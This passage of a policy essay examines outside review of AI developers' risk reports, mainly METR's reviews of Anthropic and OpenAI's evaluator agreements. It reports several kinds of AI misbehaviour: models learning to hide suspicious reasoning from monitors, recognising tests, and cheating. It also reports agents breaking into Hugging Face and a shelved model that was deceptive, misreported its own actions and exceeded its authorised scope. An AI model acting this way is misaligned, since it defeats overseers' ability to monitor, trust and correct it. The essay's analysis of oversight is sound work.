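An official may accept a safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. It is now weaker evidence of this because developers are in a hurry and AI can produce documents that seem coherent even if nobody involved understands them.

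Under one proposal, the decision-maker would sign a statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision. They would support that claim with tests of whether they can, for example, explain the safety argument, predict what would follow if part of it failed, and challenge it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether each gap matters.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its robots, using DeepMind's safety case as a starting point. They also applied it to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher. Nobody has taken the tests they designed, so it is unclear whether the tests could distinguish an official who understands a safety case from one whose staff have coached them well. Even an untested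 statement would be useful for studying deference, because an official who had not formed their own judgement would have to admit it or sign something untrue.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had much more access to Anthropic than the six reviewers had to DeepMind. In August 2025 Anthropic gave it a draft report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or otherwise acting on their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk as very low and described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

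In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk. An earlier version of the review listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake that no reader of the published report could have found. METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the reasoning the model writes before answering. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that loses reward for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report.

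METR also tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was very low but objected to much of the reasoning. One objection was that the model might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence. METR also said it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims, a claim close to DeepMind's about Gemini. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated more often than its predecessor, although METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous.

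Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than it had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

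METR's sharpest criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR, despite its privileged access, repeated the company's account that all five had changed their answers. By the time METR finished its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), correspondence with the company had shown that one of the five had never answered the question directly.

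The wording of the survey mattered more than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, so nobody could conclude from it that the risk was very low.

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research unaided, and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research since its release. METR could have run its tests before the release, but it could only learn afterwards whether anyone would report such automation. An official who had to decide before the release, with only the company's written case, would have had good reason to ask for more evidence.

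Nearly all the changes that METR recorded were to the text of the assessments, where Anthropic added information, corrected claims and promised further corrections. METR also advised Anthropic to monitor nearly 100% of sessions with its coding agent, up from 10%. This would have changed a safeguard, but METR did not report that Anthropic had done it. The reviews did not change any release, because customers were already using all these models.

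Testing the safeguards directly has produced clearer results than reading the developer's argument. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from each of two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards. The two organisations have not verified the fixes.

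METR dropped some of its objections because of explanations Anthropic gave it privately. METR may well have been right to accept them, but readers can't check that, or how far METR's criticisms influenced Anthropic's next report, in August 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding that a filter had had a gap for eleven months. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the previous report, and might not have found the gap if it had.

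### What Anthropic and OpenAI let reviewers see and publish

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get too little information and time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Even METR did its early reviews for Anthropic under an agreement that let the company veto publication, although Anthropic did not use that power on the reviews that METR published.

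A shortage of time can lead outside reviewers to rely on AI analysis that they can't fully check. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site at OpenAI that summer to investigate. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

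Anthropic changed its terms for outside review on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require the removal of only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publicly call a cut excessive as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

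METR is the only organisation with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

At OpenAI, Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" for outside assessors in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms:

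- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts at a task.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

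ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of the access it gives outside evaluators, which can include source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms for Apollo at length. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. According to OpenAI's announcement, the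 company can also ask assessors to delay publication.

The limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees may matter most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without the company's advance approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. At Boeing, an engineer's question about MCAS seems never to have reached the FAA, and an OpenAI engineer with a similar doubt could reach Apollo only with the company's knowledge.

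OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. AI companies also worry that people who work for several developers might carry secrets to rivals, and METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information. These security concerns are reasons to screen assessors and control their computers, but they don't explain why an employee who wants to report a safety problem should need the company's approval.

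| Arrangement | Who chose the reviewers | What the reviewers can see | How the developer can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of DeepMind's safety case | The reviewers themselves | Published documents | It could comment on a draft |
| METR's reviews for Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Anthropic | The full report, some internal documents and answers to questions | It could redact or veto |
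| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | It can redact narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI since November 2026 | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | It can request redactions and delays, and decline to confirm what staff said |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers risks from several developers' internal use of AI. The companies had no right to approve its publication, but METR cautions that it did not design the pilot project "to provide robust accountability".

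### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more honestly once factories neither chose nor paid them. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors, and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. The choice of METR and Apollo suggests that neither company sought a lenient reviewer, since both evaluators have published findings that embarrassed developers. But nothing obliges the companies to choose such reviewers again.

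It is harder to tell who pays the reviewers. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires its independent evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to refuse a company's terms.

Goodfire looks less independent. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the OpenAI programme as a start, thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. Goodfire's work may still make models safer, but a company that helps debug a model is poorly placed to assess it.

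A reviewer that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for information. METR learned about the training pressure and the miscounted survey only because Anthropic answered its questions, and a company that disliked a review could become less helpful. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods may affect both companies' assessments.

METR's own measurements are the best protection against repeating a developer's mistakes. METR read Anthropic's argument before forming a view, as NICE's academics do with drug companies' submissions, but it also tested the models itself, and those tests helped support its conclusion when the survey couldn't. Nobody had selected the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, but they had few facts beyond those DeepMind had published.

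### A release that OpenAI stopped itself

In at least one case, a developer's own tests have led it to shelve a model, which no outside review is known to have done. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

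This is a point in favour of letting developers assess themselves. OpenAI had the evidence and the power to act on it, and it gave up a major launch although no law required it to.

However, OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* places the decision after the Hugging Face break-in and another model's access to an Australian health database. The week before, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving outside tools. Another embarrassing incident could have hurt it more than a delay. A developer under no outside scrutiny might have weighed the same test results differently.

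OpenAI also set the standard itself. Jain said that Astra had done worse than the previous model in two safety tests, but the reports did not name the tests. Outsiders can't tell how far below the standard Astra fell, or whether an earlier model narrowly passed. Transluce's follow-up assessment, planned for early 2027, may make this clearer. It is supposed to include information on how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions, a connection the reviewers could not find for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

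None of the outside reviewers can stop a release, though METR can publish a warning. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change what it is doing.

Without any new law, a developer could give its reviewers more weight by promising to publish its reasons whenever it released a model against their written objection. The European Commission has a similar duty to explain a departure from the EMA's opinion. Outsiders could then judge the developer's reasons. Reviewers would have to finish before the release, but they are currently much too slow. METR's reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report appeared 67 and 83 days after the report.
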